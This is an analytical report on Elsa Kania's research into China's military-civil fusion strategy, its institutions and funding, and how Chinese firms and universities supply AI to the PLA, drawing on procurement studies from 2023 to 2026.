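# Elsa Kania on China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy and Artificial Intelligence

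## What is military-civil fusion, and what has Kania written about it?

Military-civil fusion (MCF, *junmin ronghe* in Chinese) is China's national strategy for joining its civilian and defence economies so that each strengthens the other. Under it, the government encourages companies, universities and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Communist Party's armed forces, to share technology, money, data and skilled people. Few people outside the study of the Chinese military took an interest in MCF until Donald Trump's first administration, when senior American officials began citing it to support policies such as banning the telecoms company Huawei from US networks.

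Elsa B. Kania is an American political scientist who has written about the PLA and artificial intelligence since 2017. She regards MCF as a serious challenge to the United States, but thinks American officials have often misdescribed it, above all by treating it as finished when Chinese leaders are still struggling to build it.

### From "integration" to "fusion"

Kania gave her plainest account of the aim of military-civil fusion in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a policy brief written with the China analyst Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They explain that large, inefficient state firms have dominated Chinese arms production for thirty years, with little connection to the country's lively commercial economy. Military-civil fusion is China's attempt to fix this. It extends well beyond weapons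 to logistics, infrastructure, big data and national defence mobilisation (preparing civilian resources for use in a war).

A narrower definition became common in Washington. In a May 2020 proclamation restricting visas for some Chinese students and researchers, the Trump administration defined MCF as the acquisition and diversion of foreign technology for military ends. Kania and Laskai object that this describes technology transfer in general. MCF can make use of stolen or purchased foreign technology, but the strategy is mostly about relations within China between the PLA and Chinese firms and universities.

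MCF (*junmin ronghe*) replaced an older and looser policy, *junmin jiehe*, which English-speaking analysts call civil-military integration (CMI). *Jiehe* suggests combining two things, while *ronghe* suggests melting them together. Official English translations often use "civil-military integration" for both terms, so anyone who reads only the English versions will miss the change.

Kania discussed the new word, "fusion", at length in *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, for The Strategy Bridge, an online journal of strategy. She writes that the shift "could be dismissed as semantic, but it is also profound". One reason she gives is that fusion implies a closer melding of the military and civilian economies than earlier leaders had attempted. Another is that Chinese officials now apply the idea to logistics, personnel and mobilisation as well as to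 research and arms. Chinese shipping companies, for example, have taken part in military drills in sea transport, and the PLA could use the same capability in a landing on Taiwan. Cities and provinces have also set up industrial parks and investment funds in the name of fusion.

Kania treats the new slogan "military-civil fusion" as a guide to what Chinese leaders want, and as only weak evidence that anything has changed. In the CNAS brief, she and Laskai call the promised fusion "primarily aspirational".

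### Four decades of trying

Kania sees a distant precursor of MCF in Mao Zedong's talk of unity between the army and the people, but the policy itself began under Deng Xiaoping in 1978. Mao had left the civilian economy in ruins, and Deng wanted military resources to help rebuild it, so state arms makers began to produce civilian goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. As the country grew richer, its leaders also wanted the civilian sector to help the military. Chinese writers call the first process *jun zhuan min*, the conversion of military work to civilian purposes, and the second *min can jun*, civilian participation in military work.

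Part of the motive for military-civil fusion was financial. The Communist Party had studied the fall of the Soviet Union and concluded that excessive military spending was one of the causes. According to the Strategy Bridge essay, Beijing has therefore usually limited increases in its military budget to 10% or less. If commercial investment also produces technology that the PLA can use, the armed forces can modernise without spending so much that they damage the economy, on which the party's legitimacy depends.

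Results in the 1990s and 2000s were disappointing. Civilian firms struggled to raise the capital or build the skills that defence work required, and the PLA kept buying from the state-owned defence conglomerates. Kania and Laskai suspect that graft and familiarity kept some top commanders loyal to those conglomerates even when a private company may have offered something better.

Accounts differ on which leader introduced "fusion." *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a Georgetown study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), dates the strategy's introduction to 2007, under President Hu Jintao. Kania mentions a 2012 speech by Hu but places the move from integration to fusion under Xi Jinping, and writes that Beijing formally launched MCF as a national strategy in 2015. Both accounts can be right if Hu introduced the idea and Xi raised its status. The earlier date, if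 anything, supports Kania's long-standing argument that Americans give Xi too much credit for MCF.

Xi gave military-civil fusion (MCF) far more weight. In January 2017 the party established the Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion, with Xi as chair. That August the government issued a science and technology plan for MCF whose priorities included artificial intelligence, biology and quantum technology. In October the party added MCF to its constitution as one of several strategies for its members to carry out. Kania got this last point wrong at first. In a note to her 2019 essay, she denied that the party had made the addition, but the 2021 brief quotes the clause. A fuller strategy outline followed in 2018, but Beijing has never published it in full. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, again listed AI among the fields for joint military and civilian work.

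Kania takes Xi's personal involvement as a sign of trouble, reasoning that he would have had less need to take charge if the earlier reforms had worked. This inference is shaky on its own, because leaders also attach their names to policies that are going well. She gives better evidence in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), her testimony to a congressional commission, where she cites a 2017 account of the problems from China's own defence-industry regulator. The regulator described too little coordination from the top, an arms industry still mostly closed to newcomers, and poor sharing of resources.

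McFaul and colleagues note that Beijing now uses the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often, at least in public. They do not know why, and they judge that its goals for the defence sector have stayed the same. The term's frequency in official speeches is therefore a poor measure of the policy today.

### Who runs it

No single ministry is in charge of MCF. The table below draws on Kania's 2023 testimony. The central commission in its first row is a different body from the Central Military Commission (CMC), through which the party commands the PLA.

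| Body | Where it sits | Part in MCF |
|---|---|---|
| Central Commission for the Development of MCF | Communist Party, under Xi | Coordinates the strategy at the highest level; provinces and some cities have their own versions |
| State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND) | Central government | Issues guidance and action plans for the defence industry |
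| MCF Promotion Department | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes MCF from within the civilian industry ministry |
| MCF Bureau, Strategic Planning Department | CMC | Probably handles long-term planning |
| Equipment Development Department | CMC | Runs a procurement website, opened in 2015, and a joint MCF fund |
| Science and Technology Commission | CMC | Funds advanced defence research and has an office for MCF and for putting research results to use |

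Kania says she finds it hard to tell how well these offices work together. Once Beijing declares a priority, local officials and companies across the country also have good reason to label their existing work as part of it, so a long list of MCF parks and projects may include a good deal of ordinary industrial policy.

### Why AI makes the strategy pressing

When governments led in advanced technology, an army could get most of what it needed from its own laboratories and arms makers, but commercial firms now lead much of the work in AI. Kania told the commission in 2023 that the centre of innovation had moved from states to companies, and she called MCF a reaction to that change. The shift is awkward for the PLA because it knows state conglomerates best, while much of the talent and technology it now wants is in private companies it has little history of working with.

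The PLA's term for building AI into weapons, intelligence work and command is intelligentization (*zhinenghua*). The Chinese government called for faster progress towards it in a July 2019 defence white paper. PLA strategists believe that AI and related technologies are causing a revolution in warfare. In her Sinica podcast interview, published by The China Project as *The myths and realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion program* (2023), Kania explained that these technologies appeal to the PLA because they give China a chance to move first instead of catching up. The United States has a long lead in older kinds of weaponry, she said, but the two sides start closer to level in newer fields.

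AI is one of several priorities of military-civil fusion. Chinese plans also list space, cyberspace, the deep sea and biotechnology, and some of the projects Kania describes have little to do with AI.

### Kania's writings

Kania took her doctorate at Harvard and has also studied in Beijing. Her first major report, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), was a CNAS study of what the PLA hoped to do with AI, with recommendations for American policy. In June 2019 she testified on Chinese military AI to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress each year. In the hearing record, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), the commission's vice chairman, Robin Cleveland, opened by warning that American universities and companies could become "unwitting partners" in MCF.

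The Strategy Bridge essay, from later the same year, covers the strategy's origins and how much it draws on American practice. The 2021 brief with Laskai has a more pointed purpose. In a 2021 Defense One article introducing the brief, Kania and Laskai wrote that the Trump administration's exaggerated messaging had created myths about MCF, and that the incoming Biden administration would need to separate fact from fiction. They also called concern about the strategy legitimate.

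Kania's most detailed survey is her April 2023 testimony, which covers the plans, institutions, funds and competitions, describes companies in six fields, and ends with advice to Congress. Its tone is more worried than the brief's. In the Sinica interview, published that July, Kania revisits the four myths for a general audience.

She seems to have published nothing devoted to MCF since. Her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, is about how the PLA commands its forces and includes a chapter on Chinese debates over AI in future warfare. In 2025 she gave an interview, CNAS's *China Military Scholar Elsa Kania on the PLA's Dramatic Modernisation*, and reviewed *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a book on Chinese deterrence. As of July 2026, the newest item in Defense One's *Author Archive* for her was still the 2021 MCF article. So her published account of the strategy stops in mid-2023,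 before most of the 2023 and 2024 contracts that McFaul and colleagues examined.

Kania's book, *Fighting to Innovate*, apparently never came out. The 2021 brief listed it as due that year from the Naval Institute Press, but by May 2021 her author page at ChinaFile, an online magazine, gave the date as 2022. As of November 2026, her CNAS biography, *Elsa B. Kania*, does not mention the book. It lists her as an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and a 2026 research fellow at the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. It also lists an earlier fellowship at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which later published the study by McFaul and colleagues. Laskai was a visiting researcher there too. Her account and that study are separate work, but they come from overlapping professional circles.

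### What open sources can show

Kania reads Chinese and works entirely from open sources. She cites party journals, state news reports, government plans, company websites, articles by Chinese defence scholars and occasional conversations in Beijing. Much of this material is available because a strategy that depends on thousands of firms and local officials has to be partly public. Chinese experts can also be frank about the strategy's problems, and she relies heavily on their complaints.

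This material is much better evidence of what officials have announced than of what resulted. A city may announce a fund of several billion yuan and raise only part of the money. Kania warns that official praise for MCF can exceed actual progress.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell which companies do military work. In a note to the Strategy Bridge essay, Kania reports that she found no explicit sign of deep military research at China's best-known internet companies, but adds that such work is possible. When she writes that a firm appears uninvolved, she is relying on public documents, and a company with customers abroad has good reason to keep military work out of them.

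Chinese sources are also getting harder to access. In 2023 Kania told the commission that Beijing was restricting foreign use of the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the main database of Chinese academic writing. She warned that American misperceptions of China could grow as a result.

### The four myths

Kania and Laskai organized their 2021 brief around four beliefs from American debate that they considered wrong or badly oversimplified. In the China Project interview, Kania acknowledged some truth in the first and the last.

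1. MCF is a new initiative, peculiar to Xi Jinping.
2. MCF gives China a clear and perhaps decisive advantage over the United States in national defence.
3. Chinese law obliges companies to take part in MCF.
4. Nearly every Chinese enterprise is already involved in MCF, so almost any collaboration between American and Chinese researchers will end up helping the PLA.

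## What does Kania say China learned from the United States, and has it caught up?

Chinese experts study American practice closely and often judge it better than their own, which is hard to reconcile with the second myth on that list, that fusion gives China a decisive advantage. Kania built her 2019 essay for The Strategy Bridge around this point. She describes MCF as partly an attempt to reproduce the strengths of the American system through government planning, and she warns Americans against envying MCF.

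### What Chinese experts have read

Chinese military researchers use *junmin ronghe*, or "military-civil fusion," as a general term that also covers the Pentagon's work with American companies and universities. Kania and Laskai report in the CNAS brief that Chinese leaders and experts still think the United States has the highest level of fusion of any country. Chinese state media often repeat a statistic that 85% of the American military's core technology comes from the private sector, and that 80% of its suppliers also sell commercially. Kania writes that Chinese colleagues often claim to be confused by Washington's alarm at a policy that looks to them like America's own.

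Some of this praise is self-serving. Kania and Laskai acknowledge that Beijing has used the parallel to accuse Washington of hypocrisy, and a Chinese scholar who wants the PLA to buy more from private firms has a motive to make the American example look good. But Laskai, writing alone for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), concluded that Chinese military planners would largely prefer an American-style defence industry, in which working with private firms helps to use resources well.

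The best evidence of borrowing is what Chinese experts read and cite. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office serving the US Congress, published a report on the potential for civil-military integration. Congress closed the office the next year, but Chinese authors still cited the report more than two decades later as an example of how to save money by using commercial technology. Kania points to a Chinese economics article from 2017 and recalls that the report came up unexpectedly in conversations on one of her trips to Beijing. She and Laskai also cite Chinese articles from 2018 and 2019 on the lessons of American fusion, and a research report from China's State Council, its cabinet, on the American laws behind it. They suggest that future Chinese reforms might imitate laws such as the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, which made it easier for US government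 laboratories to share inventions with companies.

### Institutions that look American

It is harder to show that China copied particular American institutions. Kania reports that people have likened the CMC's Science and Technology Commission to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research (in full, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency). She doesn't say who made the comparison. Any large military that wanted advanced technology might set up an office to pay for research, so the similarity alone is weak evidence of copying.

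The case for American influence is stronger for the commission's "rapid response small group", which some Chinese reports called "China's DIUx". DIUx, now called the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), is an outpost the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy and adapt commercial technology quickly. Kania told the congressional commission in 2023 that the Chinese group began in 2017, although the earlier essay cites a March 2018 news report of its launch. The group started in Shenzhen, the southern city where many of China's technology firms have their headquarters. Its early projects covered human-machine cooperation, automatic target recognition and a powered exoskeleton.

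The group has since opened units in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi province. It publishes calls for technical solutions, runs competitions and arranges partnerships with companies, usually on short deadlines. Its projects have ranged from Covid response to drone swarms. By 2023 Kania was calling it the Agile Innovation Defense Unit, and she judged that DIU was "likely its inspiration and de facto namesake". The timing, the purpose and the Chinese press's comparison all support her judgment, though she is inferring the founders' intent.

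She and Laskai also see DARPA's influence in the PLA's technology competitions. DARPA is well known for open contests, such as its 2004 and 2005 desert races for driverless vehicles. The PLA Army has run "Striding Across Obstacles", a series of contests for unmanned ground vehicles, since 2016. The Navy has held a contest for unmanned boats, and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has sponsored one in which AI systems detect and recognise objects in images. Kania notes that recognising objects this way could help automate targeting. Another contest tested software that reads text for military intelligence, and in 2020 the CMC Equipment Development Department used a wargame to develop algorithms for joint operations.

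Private firms and research institutes can enter these contests alongside the state conglomerates, so the PLA can meet suppliers it doesn't know. The ground-vehicle series most resembles a contest DARPA ran. But prize contests are an old idea, and Kania and Laskai use "in the style of DARPA" as a description, without giving evidence that the organisers were copying.

### Where the two systems differ

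Kania describes China's military-civil fusion as the American model "reflected through a glass darkly". In the United States, cooperation between the military, companies and universities grew over decades from Second World War partnerships. She and Laskai credit it with the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth aircraft. China is trying to build something comparable much faster, through plans that central, provincial and city governments carry out.

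Kania calls the American growth "organic", which understates the US government's role. The government funded much of the early research and passed laws to move it into industry, and Kania ends the essay by recalling this history of public investment. The contrast she draws is better understood as a difference in pace and central direction than as one between a state system and a private one.

China's idea of fusion is also much broader than the Pentagon's partnerships with business, and it includes activities that a comparison of MCF with only DIU or DARPA would miss. The e-commerce company JD, for example, has helped the PLA Air Force with delivery drones. Shanghai set up a militia unit with drones as early as 2015, mainly for reconnaissance. According to Kania, newer militia units specialise in protecting networks or in what Chinese sources call "online public opinion struggle", and planners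 want to recruit e-sports players and AI technicians. Several cities and provinces have formed alliances to prepare high-tech firms for mobilisation in a war.

Kania and Laskai call the rule of law and public accountability the most important part of the American model. An American company can work with the Pentagon without much fear that the government will intrude on its business or that a state-owned rival will take its technology. They think Chinese officials will struggle to offer similar protection while the party keeps extending its powers. A Chinese start-up with a valuable algorithm may prefer civilian customers if bidding for a military contract means showing its work to a state conglomerate. Kania and Laskai don't say how many firms have avoided military work for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

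### Kania's advice to Washington

Kania concludes from these differences that the United States should build on its own strengths rather than copy the Chinese model. One of those strengths, in her view, is that American companies are free to refuse military work. Many people in Washington saw this as a handicap, especially after Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Kania accepts that Chinese firms would find it much harder to refuse. But she thinks that accusing American firms of a lack of patriotism is unproductive, and that the Pentagon would do better to improve its purchasing and make the work profitable. She also suggests that open debate about the ethics of military AI may give the United States a more sustainable approach.

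Other American writers have drawn a different lesson. The air force captain Alexander Farrow, in *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, wants Washington to disrupt China's programme and strengthen its own military-civil fusion strategy. His position and Kania's may differ little in practice, since she also wants more partnership between the Pentagon and business, though she objects to central direction of the whole effort.

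Her position had shifted a little by 2023. She told the commission that China had government programmes to steer venture capital into dual-use technology, while most similar American efforts were private. She recommended that the US government do more to direct available capital towards critical technologies and that it expand DIU. The recommendation on capital comes fairly close to learning from Beijing. The 2021 brief had ended with the question of whether US policy might find useful lessons in China.

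### How much money is behind fusion?

China has appeared furthest ahead in funding. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 MCF investment funds set up since 2015, with a combined target of about $68.5 billion (447 billion yuan). That target is more than 1,500 times DIU's 2019 budget of $44 million.

Kania and Laskai themselves warn against that comparison. The $68.5 billion is their own tally of what the funds expected to raise and spend over several years. Most Chinese government funds must raise about two-thirds of their money from non-government investors, and officials often announce the target instead of the amount raised. Some funds don't spend what they raise, and some may claim to have raised more than they have. Kania and Laskai also suspect that part of the money goes back to the state-owned arms makers, which would strengthen the firms that MCF is supposed to expose to competition.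 Much of the reporting behind these caveats is from 2018.

In 2023 Kania gave the commission a much lower figure, testifying that funds had "ostensibly" dedicated tens of billions of yuan, or several billion dollars, to MCF between about 2016 and 2020. This is roughly a tenth of the earlier total or less, yet a note in the testimony cites the 2021 brief for the estimate. One fund she mentions, launched in 2016, reportedly had 30.2 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) in its first round, which would be a large part of the new total. The two figures may measure different things, such as money planned and money raised, but she does not explain the difference.

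The caveats in the 2021 brief could mean that much less money reaches new firms. Suppose the funds planned to spend the $68.5 billion over four years, or about $17 billion a year. If only the government's third arrived, that would leave $5.7 billion a year, and if half of this went back to the state-owned arms makers, new firms would get a little under $3 billion. That would still be about 65 times DIU's 2019 budget, though DIU is only one of the ways the Pentagon buys from commercial firms.

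The four years and the two reductions are assumptions, and the funds publish too little for anyone to check them properly. The starting figure is also old, since it reflects plans announced between 2015 and 2020. Kania's lower estimate from 2023 works out to perhaps one or two billion dollars a year, before any similar reduction.

### Has China caught up?

Kania's view of China's progress changed between 2019 and 2023. In 2019 she wrote that military-civil fusion was less unique and less complete than Americans often claimed. In 2021 she and Laskai contrasted America's "proven track record" with a Chinese strategy still in its early stages. By April 2023 Kania thought the scope and scale of military-civil fusion were "probably on track to exceed comparable American initiatives". She called the Chinese strategy "more ambitious by far" than the US programmes it drew on, and warned that it raised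 the risk of technological surprise. She also said the PLA had kept exceeding expectations.

She hedged this judgement heavily, saying in the same testimony that direct comparisons between the two countries were "challenging at best" and that MCF would probably fall short of true fusion. Her new evidence was mostly of increased activity, with more units of the rapid response group, more competitions and more local zones. She and Laskai had already used most of her counts of participating companies in 2021. One apparent result, a reported "rate" of military-civil fusion of nearly 80% in China's first domestically built aircraft carrier, is hard to interpret because she does not explain what the rate measures.

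Her judgement is compatible with that of the Chinese experts who rank the United States higher, because she was describing the size of a government programme and they were ranking how closely the civilian and defence sectors already work together. China could easily have a larger programme and a less integrated economy, since a country whose companies already work with the military has less need for zones, funds and slogans to bring them together.

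Kania's claim about money is harder to accept. She told the commission that if MCF fell short, a lack of resources was unlikely to be the reason, given the tens of billions reportedly committed. But the caveats she and Laskai had given about these funds in 2021 leave open the possibility that little of the money reached new firms, in which case a shortage of money could be part of the explanation.

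Since Kania testified, civilian AI has reached Chinese weapons makers quickly. Semafor reported in May 2026 that the state arms manufacturer Norinco had put a system based on DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI model, into an autonomous combat vehicle within months of the model's breakthrough in early 2025. Beihang University, which has long had ties to the defence industry, filed patents for drone swarms that use DeepSeek to make decisions.

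This is evidence against a large Chinese lag, at least in AI. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so Norinco needed no fund, contract or joint laboratory to get one. Investment totals would largely exclude this kind of transfer. But the transfer still leaves the old conglomerates in charge of turning civilian technology into weapons, which MCF was meant to change. And we can't tell from a prototype or a patent whether the PLA has a system that works in the field.

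Chinese experts are still looking to the United States for models. In 2026 Gu Jianyi, a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, called on China to learn from SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril, three private companies that sell the Pentagon rockets, data software and autonomous weapons. But according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Be wary of defence contractors*, a summary from a Mexican university, Gu also led a study that warned Beijing about the "iron triangle" of the US Defense Department, its contractors and political committees, which all gain from larger budgets and together steer security policy.

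Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the programme Google had left, helped the Pentagon identify and strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran conflict, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a *South China Morning Post* report from 6 August 2026. An employee of a leading Chinese technology company told the newspaper that such success would be hard to repeat in China because the PLA controls costs strictly and buys slowly, so private firms struggle to pay for the years of research that a comparable system would need.

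## How closely do Chinese companies and universities work with the PLA on AI?

Several prominent Americans believed that Chinese law gave companies no choice but to work with the PLA. Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that companies in China, including foreign ones, had to share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made much the same claim in January 2020 and extended it to researchers. The investor Peter Thiel wrote in *The New York Times* that an amendment to China's constitution required researchers to share all their work with the PLA.

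### Law and coercion

Kania and Laskai point out in the CNAS brief that Thiel cited the wrong constitution. The 2017 amendment was to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members, and its clause on MCF does not require companies to do anything.

Kania and Laskai also found no statute that makes participation compulsory. China's legislature put an MCF law on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by autumn 2018, but the draft made little progress over the next two years. Chinese experts complained about the delay because nobody had settled how to protect intellectual property or move technology between defence and commercial firms. Kania and Laskai argue that Beijing would hardly want a new law if it could already do everything it wished. This is only moderately persuasive because, as they also note, the party often passes laws to formalise powers it already has.

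Other Chinese laws are vague enough that officials could use them to demand technology. The National Security Law of 2015 gives every citizen and enterprise a duty to safeguard national security, and under the National Defence Law of 1997, anyone who refuses defence obligations can be punished. Kania and Laskai accept this, and also that the party doesn't need a law. If the military wants something a company holds, officials can pressure the company until it gives way, and the company has little hope of help from the courts or newspapers. So although Pompeo was wrong about the law, he was closer to right about how much power officials have over companies.

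They disagree with Pompeo mainly about what coercion can achieve. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and officials can't build a working network of suppliers by seizing one invention at a time. Kania told the congressional commission in 2023 that forced transfers were "certainly feasible" but unlikely to work on a large scale, and that Chinese policy relied mostly on incentives. Even so, a single forced transfer could harm a foreign firm whose Chinese partner holds a very valuable algorithm.

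Chinese companies sometimes resist orders they dislike. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated and then handed it over on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank customer data for a credit-scoring programme. These examples, from the CNAS brief, are weak evidence that companies would resist the PLA today. Both involve customer data and civilian regulators, and a company may think it riskier to stall the army. Both also predate the crackdown on internet companies that Beijing began in late 2020. Kania and Laskai warn against taking them as proof that the companies are independent.

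Other firms help the military willingly. Kania and Laskai wrote in Defense One that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. They thought the Trump administration had much less evidence for its accusation that TikTok took an active part in MCF.

### The ties Kania found

Kania's main example among the big internet companies is Baidu, which set up a joint laboratory with CETC, the state-owned defence electronics conglomerate, in January 2018. The laboratory was meant to apply AI, big data and cloud computing to military command and control. Baidu's partner was an established military supplier, CETC's 28th Research Institute in Nanjing, also called the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering. According to McFaul and colleagues, the institute later won five PLA contracts for AI-related work in 2023 and 2024, including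 one worth $5.1 million for a big-data system. We can't tell from the announcement what the laboratory produced, or whether any of Baidu's work ended up in a system that the PLA uses.

Baidu and iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, also helped organise the PLA's contest in machine reading for military intelligence. This put them in direct contact with the CMC's Equipment Development Department, which ran the contest, but it is a looser tie than selling the PLA a product.

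The evidence on Alibaba is thinner. The CNAS brief reports that its cloud business had "apparently" supported data centres meant to promote MCF, and that one of its vice presidents took part in a conference on military big data, though attending a conference proves very little. Huawei has a longer record of working with the PLA, including research on 5G with a PLA university, and Kania and Laskai report suspicions that it does more for the military than its executives admit. The 5G research is evidence of contact with the PLA, but it reveals little about military AI because 5G is a communications technology.

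Beijing has named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to its "national team" in AI, and each runs an open platform in a field such as driverless cars or medical imaging. The PLA and other users can use those platforms, and Kania and Laskai note that they can also use tools that American institutions publish.

Smaller specialists are often much more open about wanting military work. In The Strategy Bridge, Kania names Yunzhou Tech, which makes unmanned boats; Ziyan, which makes drones and unmanned helicopters; and Kuang-Chi Technologies, which applies machine learning to research on metamaterials (engineered materials with unusual properties) for military use. Their publicity is good evidence of what they want to sell, but weaker evidence of what the PLA has bought.

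Kania describes Tsinghua University, one of China's best, as committed to MCF as an institution. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission has supported research by Tsinghua academics on how people and machines can operate together in combat. This link is stronger than most of those above because a military body supported research on a military problem.

Tianjin's city government set up an AI Military-Civil Fusion Innovation Center, which has a partnership with the PLA's Academy of Military Science. In 2019, the center signed a cooperation agreement with SubBlue, a maker of underwater robots. In 2023, Kania told the commission that there were many such partnerships, but that their results were harder to evaluate.

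### How many firms take part?

Despite these ties, Kania and Laskai thought only a small share of Chinese technology companies did defence work. The CNAS brief cites Chinese scholars who estimated that under 1% of private high-tech enterprises did such work in 2010, and Chinese experts who put the share at 2% in 2019, mostly in supporting roles. About 1,000 private firms held a Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate at the start of 2016, only 300 more than in 2010.

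The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a far larger number, 22,000 licensed private firms at the end of 2019. Growth is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Only firms that develop or make advanced weapons systems need the weapons certificate, and many suppliers don't. A separate permit for equipment manufacturers had 2,300 private holders according to a November 2018 report, and there are secrecy clearances too, so the total depends heavily on which permits one counts. The 2% estimate is also a share of private high-tech enterprises, whereas a licensed supplier might make something ordinary. For 22,000 firms to be 2% of private high-tech enterprises, China would need 1.1 million of them.

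The necessary permits can cost as much as 1 million yuan (about $141,000) and take several years to get. Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, couldn't get them when Kania and Laskai wrote, which ruled out many of the best-known technology firms unless officials made an exception. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 moved its stock listing from the United States to China, apparently in part to qualify for sensitive work.

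### What the contracts show

These counts are old and not specific to AI. The study by McFaul and colleagues is a better test because it starts from what the PLA bought. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They identified these notices using keyword searches and a language model, and a person settled any disagreement between the two. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include drones, virtual reality and data collection as well as machine learning.

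The study identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and examined the 338 that had won two or more. Of these, 243 were nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that don't report state ownership. The table covers only the repeat winners. The study's text doesn't give a contract total for state-owned enterprises, so the figure here is an estimate based on their average contract and the share of their notices that included a price.

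| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Contracts | Total known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. CETC won 90 contracts, while iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win as many as 20. Most nontraditional vendors are small, and 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest.

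Some of these companies are also less independent than the label suggests. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. Kania and Laskai could link iFlytek to military language work only through a contest, but iFlytek Digital's military contracts now include a system for processing and translating speech and another to support decision-making. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded by a former engineer at a state aircraft institute, has received large investments from two regional governments. It sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a firm that isn't state-owned supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

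The data exclude classified contracts, which may well go to different suppliers, and are missing a set of notices from the first four months of 2023. About a quarter of the notices list no price, and the known prices total $535.5 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. McFaul and colleagues say their sample may not represent PLA buying as a whole.

They also found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, about the same as the 63% for state-owned enterprises. They took this as a sign of real competition, but I would put little weight on the comparison.

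The notices list only the three most competitive bidders, so they leave out many losing bids. Small companies may also be bidding for different work from the conglomerates.

The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though the figure printed in the study is 16%. The increase could reflect more buying or just a larger share of purchases being announced publicly.

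The Seven Sons of National Defence, the seven universities closest to the arms industry, won 114 contracts, 33 of which went to Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research body, won 92. But a little over half of the research institutions' contracts went to others, with many going to civilian universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

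Kania and Laskai wrote in 2021 that many institutions working with the military were fairly easy to identify, at least for the time being, because they often advertised the work. That is less true now. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's China Defence Universities Tracker, which rates universities by risk, rated 29 of the 51 universities with repeat contracts "high" or "very high" and 14 "medium" or "low". It didn't list the other eight. East China Normal University, rated "low", won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

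### What the PLA is asking for

The Georgetown group has since studied the PLA's requests for proposals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. One was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to predict social unrest from news and social media, or to make and detect deepfakes.

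Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. They were also surprisingly explicit about sensitive military needs, which Probasco and colleagues attribute to the PLA wanting to reach commercial firms outside the usual defence industry. This supports Kania's view that the PLA is trying to attract companies more than conscript them. The requests don't show how many companies delivered something useful. The original documents are no longer online, and the report doesn't cite them individually, so outsiders will struggle to check the details.

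Some requests name commercial products. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes requests to deploy language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and documents seeking DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs. A contractor can download an open model or buy a drone from a dealer without the maker's help, so a request for Alibaba's model is not evidence that Alibaba works with the PLA.

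DeepSeek is the clearest case. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found that private companies had won most of the PLA contracts to build tools around DeepSeek's models. The report suggests that private firms may react faster than state-owned ones. Sunny Cheung examined several hundred procurement tenders over six months for the report. Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all of the tenders. Reuters itself counted about a dozen from PLA-affiliated bodies that mentioned DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News.

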